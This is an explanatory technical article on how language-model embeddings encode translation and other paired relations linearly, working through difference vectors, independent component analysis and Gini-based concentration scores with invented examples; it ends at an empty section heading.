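# Linear Encoding of Translation and Other Paired Relations in Language Model Representations

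## Paired texts and the difference between their vectors

A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of usually several hundred or several thousand numbers. Some texts come in pairs, such as an English sentence and its French translation, a question and its answer, or a country and its capital. Subtracting the first text's vector from the second's gives the distance and direction between them. If this difference is about the same for all pairs with the same relation, the model encodes the relation linearly, and adding the difference to the first text's vector gives approximately the second's.

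The idea began with vectors for single words in 2013. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) extended it to whole texts in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*. They compared the geometry of text pairs with the task scores of 25 models on five tasks built from such pairs. The two were closely correlated for translation. Results for the other tasks were more mixed, and interpreting them requires some care about what "linear" means and what the pairing itself contributes.

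### From text to vector

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then revises these vectors, and each layer mixes in information from other tokens. The vector for "bank" therefore differs depending on whether it is beside "river" or "loan". A hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer, so a ten-token sentence passing through 30 layers produces 300 hidden states. A generative model, which writes text, predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

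An embedding is a single vector for a whole text, and an embedding model is a language model built to output one. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual methods. Some models average the vectors of all the tokens (mean pooling), while others keep only the last token's vector. Most recent models also go through contrastive fine-tuning, which moves the embeddings of matching texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. The embeddings tested in *MTEB* took up between 1.2 and 16.4 kilobytes per text, or roughly 300 to 4,100 numbers at four bytes each.

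Many papers use "embedding" for both the hidden states of a generative model and the pooled vectors of a fine-tuned embedding model. The distinction matters because pooling and fine-tuning may remove a regularity that was present in the hidden states, or create one that was not present at any single token.

### The difference vector

Write f(t) for the embedding of a text t. For a pair made up of t and its partner t′, the difference vector is f(t′) − f(t). Which side comes first is a matter of convention, since swapping them only flips the sign. Here are three English-French pairs with invented embeddings of two numbers each:

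| English | Embedding | French | Embedding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep. | (1, 2) | Le chat dort. | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| It is raining. | (4, 2) | Il pleut. | (6, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Where is the station? | (2, 5) | Où est la gare ? | (4, 6) | (2, 1) |

The sentences are unrelated, and their embeddings are far apart. But the difference between the two embeddings in each pair is identical across pairs, because subtraction removes whatever the two members of a pair have in common.

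Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, state the reasoning formally for hidden states. Suppose a list of concept values c underlies each text, and the model's vector for that text is z = Ac for some fixed matrix A. The difference between two vectors is then A times the change in c, so concepts that don't change contribute nothing. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three concepts change, while the shape and the object cancel out. In an ideal translation pair, only the language would change. Real translations also shift in length, formality and emphasis, which is one reason "linearly encoded" can mean several things.

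### Four claims behind one phrase

At least four different claims go by the name, and a result that supports one of them may say nothing about the next.

| Claim | Condition on the pairs |
|---|---|
| Constant offset | Every difference equals the same vector v |
| Shared direction | Every difference is a positive multiple of v, but the multiple varies |
| Few directions | Every difference is a combination of a small number of fixed vectors |
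| Affine map | f(t′) = W f(t) + b, with one matrix W and one vector b for all pairs |

The invented pairs above satisfy the constant offset exactly. If the French embeddings were instead at (3, 3), (8, 4) and (8, 8), the differences would be (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3). These point the same way but differ in length, so the pairs share a direction but have no constant offset. The best single offset is the average difference, (4, 2). Adding it to the embedding of the cat sentence gives (5, 4), but the French partner is at (3, 3), so the error is as large as the true difference.

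Illustrating the few-directions claim takes at least three dimensions. The differences (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 0) have no common direction, and the first two are at right angles, but all three lie in one plane because their third number is zero. That is a mild restriction in three dimensions, but it would be a striking regularity in a thousand. One direction in the plane might correspond to the change of language and another to formality, since French speakers have to choose between *tu* and *vous*.

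An affine map can be exact even when all the other claims fail. Suppose four English sentences are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and rotating each point 90 degrees counterclockwise about the origin gives the position of its French translation. The differences are then (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). They point in four different directions, span the plane and average to zero, so the pairs share no common offset, although a single matrix maps every English sentence to its translation.

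The first three rows of the table run from strong to weak, but the affine map does not fit into that order. A constant offset implies an affine map (take W to be the identity matrix and b to be the offset), but a shared direction does not. Suppose four English sentences are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the differences between them and their French partners are (1, 0) for the first three and (3, 0) for the fourth. All four differences have the same direction. However, the only affine map that fits the first three pairs sends the fourth sentence to (2, 1), and its French partner is at (4, 1).

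An affine map is meaningful only if it also works on pairs that weren't used to fit it, because a map can fit a small set of pairs perfectly even when the relation isn't affine. In two dimensions, W and b together have six free numbers and three pairs supply only six equations, so a perfect fit is guaranteed unless the English points fall on a line. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, a perfect fit is guaranteed for up to 1,001 pairs in general position. Two of the datasets that Myntti and colleagues used have 80 and 90 pairs.

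Real embeddings satisfy none of these conditions exactly, so researchers measure how nearly they hold, and the choice of measure matters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines which statements about a vector space remain true after an invertible affine map, such as stretching one axis. These maps keep constant offsets constant across pairs, parallel differences parallel, and planes flat, but they can change angles. For example, the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.98, close to the value of 1 for vectors that point the same way. A claim based on cosines that differences are nearly parallel therefore depends partly on the scale of the axes.

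### From word analogies to the linear representation hypothesis

The constant offset is the oldest of the four. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined word vectors from a small neural network trained to predict text. They proposed that all word pairs in a given relation are "related by the same constant offset". In the famous example, the vector for *king* minus the vector for *man* plus the vector for *woman* is very close to the vector for *queen*. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. On 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?", they answered 39.6 percent correctly with their best vectors. Guessing would get a small fraction of one percent right.

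Success on an analogy question requires only that the right word be the nearest candidate, which is a much weaker condition than equal offsets. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) is among the papers that criticise the test for confounding several properties of the vectors.

*Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013) introduced the affine idea to the field in the same year, in a slightly stricter form without the added vector b. It trained separate word vectors for each language and fitted a matrix W that brought the vectors of 5,000 frequent words as close as possible to those of their translations. On the next 1,000 words, which the fit had not used, the nearest Spanish word to the mapped English vector was the dictionary translation 33 percent of the time, and 53 percent with much larger training texts.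 The best English vectors had 800 numbers and the Spanish ones 200, so a matrix could map between the languages even though no difference vector could be computed. One matrix is not always enough. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate maps to different neighbourhoods of the vocabulary and found that the maps differed more the further apart the neighbourhoods were.

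The linear representation hypothesis is a broader thesis that grew out of this work. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal vectors. The survey counts two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis, which says that all features are represented this way, is false as it stands, since several models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version makes the claim for only some features, so no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature was not one of them.

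Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming a feature is represented linearly should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. This seems right, as translation shows. Their survey lists English-to-French among the features for which researchers have reported a linear representation, but the evidence comes from pairs of single words in the final layer of one generative model, LLaMA-2 7B. Whether pooled embeddings of whole sentences behave the same way needs to be tested separately.

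### What belongs to the pair and what belongs to the two sets

If we compare each left shoe in a hundred pairs with its partner, size, colour and style cancel, leaving only the difference between left and right. If we then re-pair the left and right shoes at random, every pair still has a left shoe and a right shoe, but a child's sandal may be matched with a large boot. The contrast between left and right is a dataset-level signal, because it separates the two sets however the shoes are paired. Agreement in size and style exists only when each shoe has its true partner, so it is a pair-specific signal.

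The same thing happens with the three sentences in the first table. If we pair each English sentence with the next French one down, and the last English sentence with the first French one, the differences become (5, 1), (0, 4) and (1, −2). They are no longer alike, but their average is still (2, 1), because the average difference is the mean of the French embeddings minus the mean of the English ones, however the sentences are paired. The size and direction of the average offset are therefore properties of the dataset as a whole, while how much the offset varies from pair to pair depends on the pairing.

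A dataset-level difference is easy to confuse with a relation between paired items. Fournier and colleagues point out that if country names occupy one region of the space and capital cities another, the offset from France to Beijing will be roughly parallel to the offset from China to Paris. Parallel offsets alone therefore do not show that the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country. Similarly, a classifier that sorts sentences by language needs only the dataset-level difference, since its training data includes language labels but no pairing.

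Myntti and colleagues call the pair-specific signal "local" and the dataset-level signal "global". In the same paper, they also use "local" structure to mean a text's nearest neighbours. *Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities in Monolingual Embeddings* (2017) uses "local" for the geometry around a single word and "global" for the distances among all words. The terms "pair-specific" and "dataset-level" avoid this ambiguity.

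### Scoring a model and comparing rankings

Researchers need scores for the models to find out whether this geometry matters in practice. The standard source is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which Muennighoff and colleagues launched with 58 datasets covering eight types of task. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

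Bitext mining is the task that tests translation. The model embeds two sets of sentences, each in a different language, and the evaluation matches each sentence in the first set to the sentence in the second with the highest cosine similarity. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed matches that are correct) and recall (the share of true matches found). Myntti and colleagues used the Tatoeba dataset, pairing English with each of ten other languages.

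Bitext mining does not subtract an offset before comparing vectors, so it can mismatch sentences even when the encoding is perfectly linear. In the first table, every difference is exactly (2, 1), but the English cat sentence has a cosine of 0.95 with its French translation and 0.99 with the French question about the station. Mining therefore picks the wrong sentence and gets two of three matches right. This can happen when the offset is large compared with the distances between sentences, so any link between linearity and performance has to be established by measurement.

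Myntti and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' order on the geometric measure with their order by benchmark score. Each model has a rank on each list, and g is the gap between the two. With n models and no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σg² / (n(n² − 1)). It equals 1 when the two orders are the same, −1 when one reverses the other, and lies near 0 when they are unrelated. If two lists of five models differ only in that the top two are swapped, the squared gaps add up to 2 and the coefficient is 0.9. The coefficient depends only on order, so a model that leads by a tiny margin gets the same rank as one that leads by forty points.

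With 25 models and a coefficient of 0.97, a model's positions in the two lists typically differ by slightly under two places (root mean square). At 0.4 they typically differ by about eight places, close to the ten expected for unrelated rankings.

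## How independent component analysis finds a language direction

Finding the average offset takes one subtraction when every text has a language label, but independent component analysis (ICA) needs no labels or pairs. Researchers pool the embeddings of both sets of texts, and the algorithm searches for axes along which the values have a strongly non-Gaussian distribution. If one of these axes separates English from French, the separation must already be a prominent feature of the embeddings, because the algorithm had no information about which language each text was in.

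### The mixing model

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. The problem is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. In matrix form, the model is x = As, where x holds the recordings, s holds the voices (the sources), and A is the mixing matrix. If A has an inverse W, then s = Wx.

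Joshi and colleagues used the same equation for hidden states, with concept values as the sources. ICA also assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another.

In an invented example, half the texts are English and half are French, and half the texts in each language are questions and half are statements. L is +1 for English and −1 for French, Q is +1 for a question and −1 for a statement, and each text's embedding is L × (2, 1) + Q × (1, 2).

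| Text | L | Q | Embedding | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question | +1 | +1 | (3, 3) | (1.41, 0) |
| English statement | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| French question | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) |
| French statement | −1 | −1 | (−3, −3) | (−1.41, 0) |

Going from French to English adds (4, 2) to the embeddings of both questions and statements, so language has a constant offset here. But both numbers in each embedding depend on both language and sentence type, so an analyst who sees only the four points has to work out how to separate the two properties.

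### Whitening and the rotation it leaves open

ICA first centres the data by subtracting the mean, which is already zero in this example. It then whitens the data by choosing new axes so that the values along different axes are uncorrelated and the values along each axis have a variance of 1.

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA picks the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. In the example, the first principal component runs along the diagonal (1, 1) and has a variance of 9, while the second runs along (1, −1) and has a variance of 1. Dividing the values along each component by their standard deviation, 3 for the first and 1 for the second, gives the last column of the table.

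The whitened values are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever the first is 1.41 or −1.41, the second must be 0. Hyvärinen and Oja use the same diamond of four points, at a different scale, to show that zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence.

Any rotation of whitened data is also white, so we cannot use variances and correlations to determine which rotation is right. With n components, the rotation has n(n − 1)/2 unknown angles: one for two components and 496 for 32.

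PCA doesn't help find this rotation. Its first component in the example is 1.41 for English questions, −1.41 for French statements and 0 for everything else, so it mixes language and sentence form equally. PCA uses variance but not the shape of the distribution, which can reveal a rotation that variance barely reflects. In an example from *WordICA* (Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen, 2010), an early application of ICA to words and their contexts, rotating a set of points changed the variance along the horizontal axis only from 0.086 to 0.089, but lowered the kurtosis, a measure of the distribution's shape, from 2.38 to 1.87.

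### The search for non-Gaussian projections

By the central limit theorem, the distribution of a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than those of the variables themselves. A projection that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source. ICA rotates the axes until the projections are as non-Gaussian as possible.

For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable, positive for one that is usually near zero with occasional large values, and negative for one that is flat or has two humps. Rotating the first whitened axis in the example gives:

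| Rotation | Values of the four texts | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | −1 |
| 22.5° | 1.31, 0.54, −0.54, −1.31 | −1.5 |
| 45° | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −2 |

On the axis at 45 degrees, both English texts are at +1 and both French texts are at −1. The perpendicular axis separates questions from statements in the same way.

Kurtosis has a practical weakness. Because it depends on fourth powers, a single value of 10 in a sample of 10,000 adds 1 to the estimate. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can take its place, including some that resist outliers. A common choice is log cosh, which grows only about as fast as y itself when y is large. The search then maximises

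J(y) = [E log cosh(y) − E log cosh(ν)]²,

where E stands for the average and ν is a standard Gaussian variable. The average of log cosh is about 0.375 for the Gaussian and 0.434 for a variable that is +1 or −1 equally often. J approximates negentropy, the amount by which a variable's entropy falls short of that of a Gaussian with the same variance. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, among uncorrelated components, maximising total negentropy is the same as minimising mutual information, the standard measure of dependence.

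FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, starts from a random vector w of length 1 in the space of whitened data z. It replaces w with E[z tanh(w·z)] − E[1 − tanh²(w·z)] w, where tanh is the slope of log cosh, and rescales the result to length 1. It repeats this update until the old and new vectors lie along the same line. To find several components, it keeps their vectors at right angles to one another, which keeps the components uncorrelated.

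Even a perfect run of independent component analysis recovers the sources only up to order, sign and scale. The equation x = As doesn't determine the order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. By convention, every component is scaled to a variance of 1, but its sign remains arbitrary, so English may have positive values on the language component in one run and negative values in the next.

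The axis used to read a component from an embedding also generally differs from the direction in which that component moves the embedding. In the example, L = (2x₁ − x₂)/3, so the reading axis points along (2, −1), while the offset between the languages points along (2, 1). The language direction, as the term has been used so far, is the direction of this offset, which is a column of the mixing matrix.

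ICA cannot separate two or more Gaussian sources from each other. Two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the data contain no information about the original axes. ICA can still pick out the sources that are not Gaussian, and a single Gaussian source among them causes no problem.

### Why language should stand out

A set of translation pairs contains equal numbers of texts in each language, so a component that encodes only language takes two values equally often. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, these values are +1 and −1. The component's fourth power is then always 1, so its excess kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2. This is the lowest possible value, because for any variable y with the same mean and variance, the average of y⁴ is at least the square of the average of y², which is 1.

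Real components also contain other variation. If language accounts for a share r of the variance along an axis and independent Gaussian variation accounts for the rest, the excess kurtosis is −2r². It is −1.62 when r is 0.9 but only −0.5 when r is 0.5, so the distribution along a language axis quickly becomes closer to Gaussian as noise increases.

The kurtosis of a language component also depends on the balance of languages in the pool. If one language makes up a share p of the pool, a component that encodes only language has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This rises from −2, the lowest possible value, in a balanced pool to 0 when p is about 21 percent, where kurtosis alone cannot distinguish the component from a Gaussian one. When p is 3 percent, the excess kurtosis is about +28.

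PCA has no comparable reason to single out language, because it ranks directions by variance and topic may account for much more variance than language. Hyvärinen and Oja show an example with two separate clusters in which the first principal component is perpendicular to the direction that separates them, so it misses the separation completely.

Variance still matters to ICA in practice. The scikit-learn version of FastICA, which Myntti and colleagues used, keeps only the highest-variance principal components, up to the number the user requests, before it searches for a rotation. Whitening then scales these components to equal variance. With 32 components, a language difference that falls mostly on the thirtieth therefore gets the same weight as one on the first, but a difference that falls on the fortieth is discarded before the search. If ICA finds no language component, the model may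 encode language nonlinearly, or the linear difference may just be small.

Myntti and colleagues found that when they requested large numbers of components, FastICA either failed to converge or no longer concentrated the paired differences in one component. They attribute this to their small and homogeneous datasets. The smallest has only 160 embeddings, and even with 32 components FastICA has to estimate 496 angles from them. With so few points, some directions will look non-Gaussian by chance. Hyvärinen and Oja call this overlearning and recommend reducing the number of dimensions to prevent it.

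### Shared axes of meaning in word vectors

Most of the earlier evidence that ICA works on language comes from vectors for single words. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, compared ICA with PCA on 512-dimensional English word vectors. Their test takes four words with extreme values on a component and adds an intruder from elsewhere. If the component has a clear meaning, the intruder should be easy to spot. GPT-3.5 spotted it in 46 percent of cases for ICA, 27 percent for PCA and 28 percent for the original dimensions, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A perfect score was not possible because they tested both ends of every component, and usually only one end had a meaning.

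In about 70 percent of Musil and Mareček's components, most of the strongly associated words were at one end. In the rest, the words were spread over both ends. Musil and Mareček suspect that these two-ended components are mostly noise, because ICA returns as many components as the user requests even if the data have fewer sources. Treating two-ended components as noise would be misleading for translation pairs, where a language component should have half the texts at each end.

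Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, fitted ICA separately to 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They then matched axes between languages by how strongly their values correlated across translated words. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in all seven languages. The axes from PCA matched much less well.

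These are axes of meaning that several languages share. None of them could have been a language axis, because each fit included only one language. The result matters here mainly as evidence that ICA recovers something real about the vectors, since separate fits to separately trained vectors produced similar axes.

FastICA starts from random vectors, so two runs on the same data can differ. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) checked how consistent the components are across runs using Icasso, a procedure from brain imaging. Icasso runs ICA several times, measures the similarity of every pair of components by the absolute value of their correlation, and groups similar components into clusters. They define a cluster's quality index as the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all components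 outside the cluster. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.05, the index is 0.9.

They ran ICA ten times on word vectors from the same collection that Yamagiwa and colleagues used. Of 300 clusters per language, 118 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese had an index above 0.8, so fewer than half of the components in each language were stable enough to be candidates for matching. Statistical tests then linked stable components across languages into 47 groups, 26 of which covered all three languages, so some axes are shared. Five people fluent in all three languages judged whether the matched axes had similar meanings, but their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

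### Hidden states, and the trouble with convergence

Li and colleagues also tried ICA on vectors from BERT, an early transformer, but it did not converge. They attributed this mainly to a shortage of parallel text. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, had far more data but also had trouble with convergence. They collected a million hidden states from each layer of three small generative models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Standard FastICA converges only when every component has stabilized, which happened in just 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

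Three changes helped. Liu and Han first divided each hidden state by its length so that a few very large vectors no longer dominated the whitening, which raised the number of accepted layers to 8. They then accepted a layer once 95 percent of its components had settled and flagged the remaining components as unstable, which raised the number to 10. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

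Dividing by length is nonlinear, so the resulting components are linear in the rescaled hidden states rather than the original ones. If French text had systematically longer vectors than English text, this step would discard part of the difference between the two languages. It changes nothing for the many embedding models that already output vectors of length 1.

In all three models, the ICA directions had much higher excess kurtosis than random directions, which stayed near 0. This partly confirms that the algorithm worked, since ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding interpretable directions in hidden states, provide a more informative comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Its training does not reward non-Gaussianity, yet its directions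 also had higher kurtosis than random directions, though lower than the ICA directions.

Most ICA components had a moderately similar counterpart among the sparse autoencoder's directions, though in a sample of nine, the cosine similarity of the closest match ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. On a benchmark that trains classifiers on a handful of components, for example to recognise the topic of a news article, ICA was competitive with sparse autoencoders and clearly better than PCA. ICA was also better at removing one concept while leaving others intact when a small or medium number of components was deleted. With more deletions, the autoencoders matched and sometimes outperformed ICA. They have more directions available, because ICA can return at most one component per dimension.

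Liu and Han labelled 150 randomly chosen components by hand and found a usable description for 142. This is encouraging, but they sampled only components that had converged, and their audit gives no comparable rate for random directions or sparse autoencoders.

One of the 150 is a language component. It responds to Turkish text in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B and has an excess kurtosis of +28. This fits the argument about balance, because Turkish is rare in a general text collection, so the component is near zero for almost every token and large for a few. In a balanced pool of English and Turkish sentences, a pure language component would have the lowest possible excess kurtosis. Liu and Han's result shows that ICA can isolate a language in a generative model, but they did not use translation pairs, so it gives no evidence about how translations align.

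### Is independence a fair assumption?

Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings are an unusual input for ICA, which is normally applied to sound recordings, images and other continuous signals. They justify this choice by its past success on embeddings. That is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the components are independent.

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, tested whether the components of 300-dimensional word vectors are independent. If two components with variance 1 are independent, the product of their squares must average 1. The average was 1.93 for an axis about dishes and one about beer, and 2.32 for one about DNA and one about acids. It was close to 1 for unrelated pairs, such as dishes and statesmen. The DNA and acid axes tend to be active together because words like *ribose*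 have large values on both. The components are uncorrelated, but many pairs about related topics are not independent.

Language is a better candidate than topic because translation pairs present the same content once in each language, so knowing that a text is French gives no information about its subject. Independence can still fail if translation also shifts length or formality, or if the model spreads out English sentences more than French ones. Oyama and colleagues' measure could not detect such failures. The square of a component that is always +1 or −1 is always 1, so its average product with the other component's square is 1 regardless of how the other component varies with language. Testing independence from language requires comparing the other components' distributions in the two languages.

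Question-answer pairs are harder for ICA because an answer may differ from its question in length, punctuation and tone. If these always change together, ICA cannot separate them and will return a single component for all three.

ICA can find a language direction even if the components are not fully independent. Hyvärinen and Oja note that when the model x = As is wrong, ICA still returns the directions in which the data look least Gaussian, as an older technique called projection pursuit aims to do. Two well-separated clusters of equal size are strongly non-Gaussian along the line between them, whether or not the remaining components are independent. Treating all 32 components as separate properties of the text would still be risky.

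The fit also doesn't use information about which texts are translations of each other. Re-pairing the French sentences at random would leave the pool, and therefore every component, unchanged. We use the pairing only afterwards, when we subtract the component values of one text from those of its translation.

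## Measuring how far a paired difference is concentrated in one component

Myntti and colleagues compare embedding models by reducing the differences in component values to one number for each model and dataset. The number is high when the two texts in a pair differ a lot in one component and very little in the others. We would expect this pattern from a model that encodes language linearly and otherwise gives a sentence and its translation almost the same embedding.

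### The procedure step by step

For N pairs of texts, the steps are:

1. Embed all 2N texts and fit ICA to the pooled embeddings, with 32 components in the main experiments.
2. Use the fitted ICA to convert each embedding into 32 component values.
3. Within each pair, subtract one text's component values from its partner's.
4. For each component, average the absolute values of these differences over all pairs.
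5. Compute the Gini coefficient of the 32 averages.

ICA is fitted to the texts' representations, not to the differences between them, so a large difference on one axis is a finding rather than a product of the fit. Fitting ICA to the difference vectors would be another method, because centring would remove any constant offset before ICA looked for components.

The conversion in step 2 subtracts the mean of the data and multiplies by a matrix. The mean cancels within each pair, so step 3 gives the same result as multiplying the difference vector f(t′) − f(t) by that matrix. The procedure therefore describes the difference vector along 32 new axes.

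Step 4 takes absolute values before averaging, so differences with opposite signs don't cancel. If a component rises by 1 in half the pairs and falls by 1 in the other half, its average offset is 0, but its average absolute difference is 1. A large average absolute difference can therefore come from a consistent shift or from scatter across pairs.

For step 5, sort the n averages from smallest to largest, call them d₁ to dₙ, and let D be their total. The Gini coefficient, in the form that Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, use, is

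G = 1 − 2 Σ (dₖ / D) × (n − k + ½) / n.

G is 0 when all the averages are equal and reaches its maximum, (n − 1)/n, when only one of them is above zero. The maximum is 0.5 for two components and 0.97 for 32. If one component has a large average and the others all have the same smaller average, G is the large component's share of the total minus 1/n.

The four texts used earlier to explain ICA, an English question and statement and their French counterparts, make up two translation pairs. Both pairs have the same differences, but these look quite different depending on the axes:

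| Axes | Average absolute differences | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 4 and 2 | 0.17 |
| Whitened principal components | 1.41 and 1.41 | 0 |
| Independent components | 2 and 0 | 0.5 |

The principal components spread the change of language evenly over both axes, while ICA puts all of it on one. Myntti and colleagues call such a component a peak because it stands out in a bar chart of the averages. In their English-French example, multilingual-e5-large-instruct has a clear peak. EmbeddingGemma has no clear peak and scores lower on the English-French task.

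The analysis covered 1,450 combinations of model, dataset and prompting. One reason for choosing ICA over sparse autoencoders was that it takes little compute, with a typical fit finishing in about half an hour.

Half of these combinations use a prompt, a short instruction such as "Retrieve parallel sentences" placed before the first text in each pair but not the second. Because the prompt and the language always change together, ICA can't separate them, and a peak may reflect either. The results without prompts are therefore easier to interpret.

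### An idealised set of translations

Myntti and colleagues don't calculate what coefficient a good model should get, but an idealised example that is not from their paper gives a rough idea.

Suppose one of the 32 components encodes only language. By default, scikit-learn's *FastICA* scales every component to a variance of 1, so this component is +1 for each English text and −1 for each French text, and its values for the two texts in a pair always differ by 2. The other 31 components encode content. Each has a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, and its values for the two texts in a pair have a correlation of r.

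The difference between two such values has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r). The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 is √(2/π), about 0.798, times its standard deviation. The average absolute difference in each content component is therefore 0.798 × √(2(1 − r)), or 1.128 × √(1 − r).

| Correlation r | Difference in each content component | Total over 31 components | Gini coefficient |
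|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 24.7 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 11.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 3.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The coefficient is only 0.12 despite the correlation of 0.9, because the 31 modest differences add up to more than five times the difference in the language component.

A larger gap between the languages can't make up for this. A component with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 can have an average paired difference of at most 2, and the language component already reaches that maximum. If a model placed its English and French sentences twice as far apart, the scaling would bring the difference back to 2. Among models with a clean language component, the coefficient depends only on how closely translations agree in everything else. Only true partners agree in this way, so re-pairing the texts at random would lower the coefficient even though the language component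 stayed the same.

The coefficient can also be low when translations agree closely in content. If language accounts for only a quarter of the variance in its component, and the rest comes from content with a correlation of 0.99 between partners, then partners differ by about 1 in that component instead of 2, and the coefficient drops from 0.33 to 0.19. With no language component, the 32 averages would be equal and the coefficient would be 0, however well the translations agreed.

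Real components aren't Gaussian and don't all have the same correlation, so the table shows how the score behaves but doesn't predict its value for any particular model. It also suggests caution about borrowing thresholds from other work. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a model's hidden states into subspaces and uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly they affect the output. It treats values above 0.6 as good and values below 0.3 as showing no significant concentration. In the idealised translations, a score of 0.6 requires a correlation of about 0.999 in every content component. If that correlation were 0.9, the score would be far below 0.3 even with a perfectly clean language component.

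The coefficient also depends on how the parts are scaled. In one example from the same paper, it is 0.46 for the raw effects, 0.22 after dividing each effect by the size of its subspace, and 0.52 after dividing by the variance. Scaling all ICA components to equal variance therefore affects the score, because it gives a minor aspect of content as much influence as a major one.

### Why the Gini coefficient, and what it misses

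Hurley and Rickard set out six properties that a measure of concentration should have and tested 15 common measures. Only the Gini coefficient had all six. Three of the properties matter here. Multiplying every value by the same number leaves the coefficient unchanged, so the overall size of a model's paired differences doesn't affect it. Adding the same amount to every value lowers it, as happens when translations agree less in content. Adding values of zero raises it, so scores for different numbers of components are hard to compare.

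Myntti and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient for more practical reasons. It matched their visual impression of the peaks and barely changed between runs of ICA. They also considered the peak-to-mean ratio (the largest average divided by the mean) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), but they give no stability figures for either.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality in general, and a single peak is only one form of inequality. Three variations on the idealised example illustrate the problem:

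| Arrangement | Gini coefficient | Peak-to-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language in one component; r = 0.99 in the other 31 | 0.33 | 11.6 |
| Language split equally over two components; r = 0.99 elsewhere | 0.39 | 7.3 |
| No language component; r = 0.9 in 16 components and 0.99 in 16 | 0.26 | 1.5 |

Splitting language over two components raises the Gini coefficient, because each then has a difference of 1.41 and together they contribute 2.83 to the total instead of 2. In the last row, the coefficient is fairly high even though there is no peak, only because translations agree better on some aspects of content than on others. The peak-to-mean ratio ranks the three arrangements in the order we would want.

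A high coefficient is therefore good evidence that paired differences are uneven, but weaker evidence that they are concentrated in one component. Reporting both measures, or checking the bar charts for every model, would help.

### The number of components

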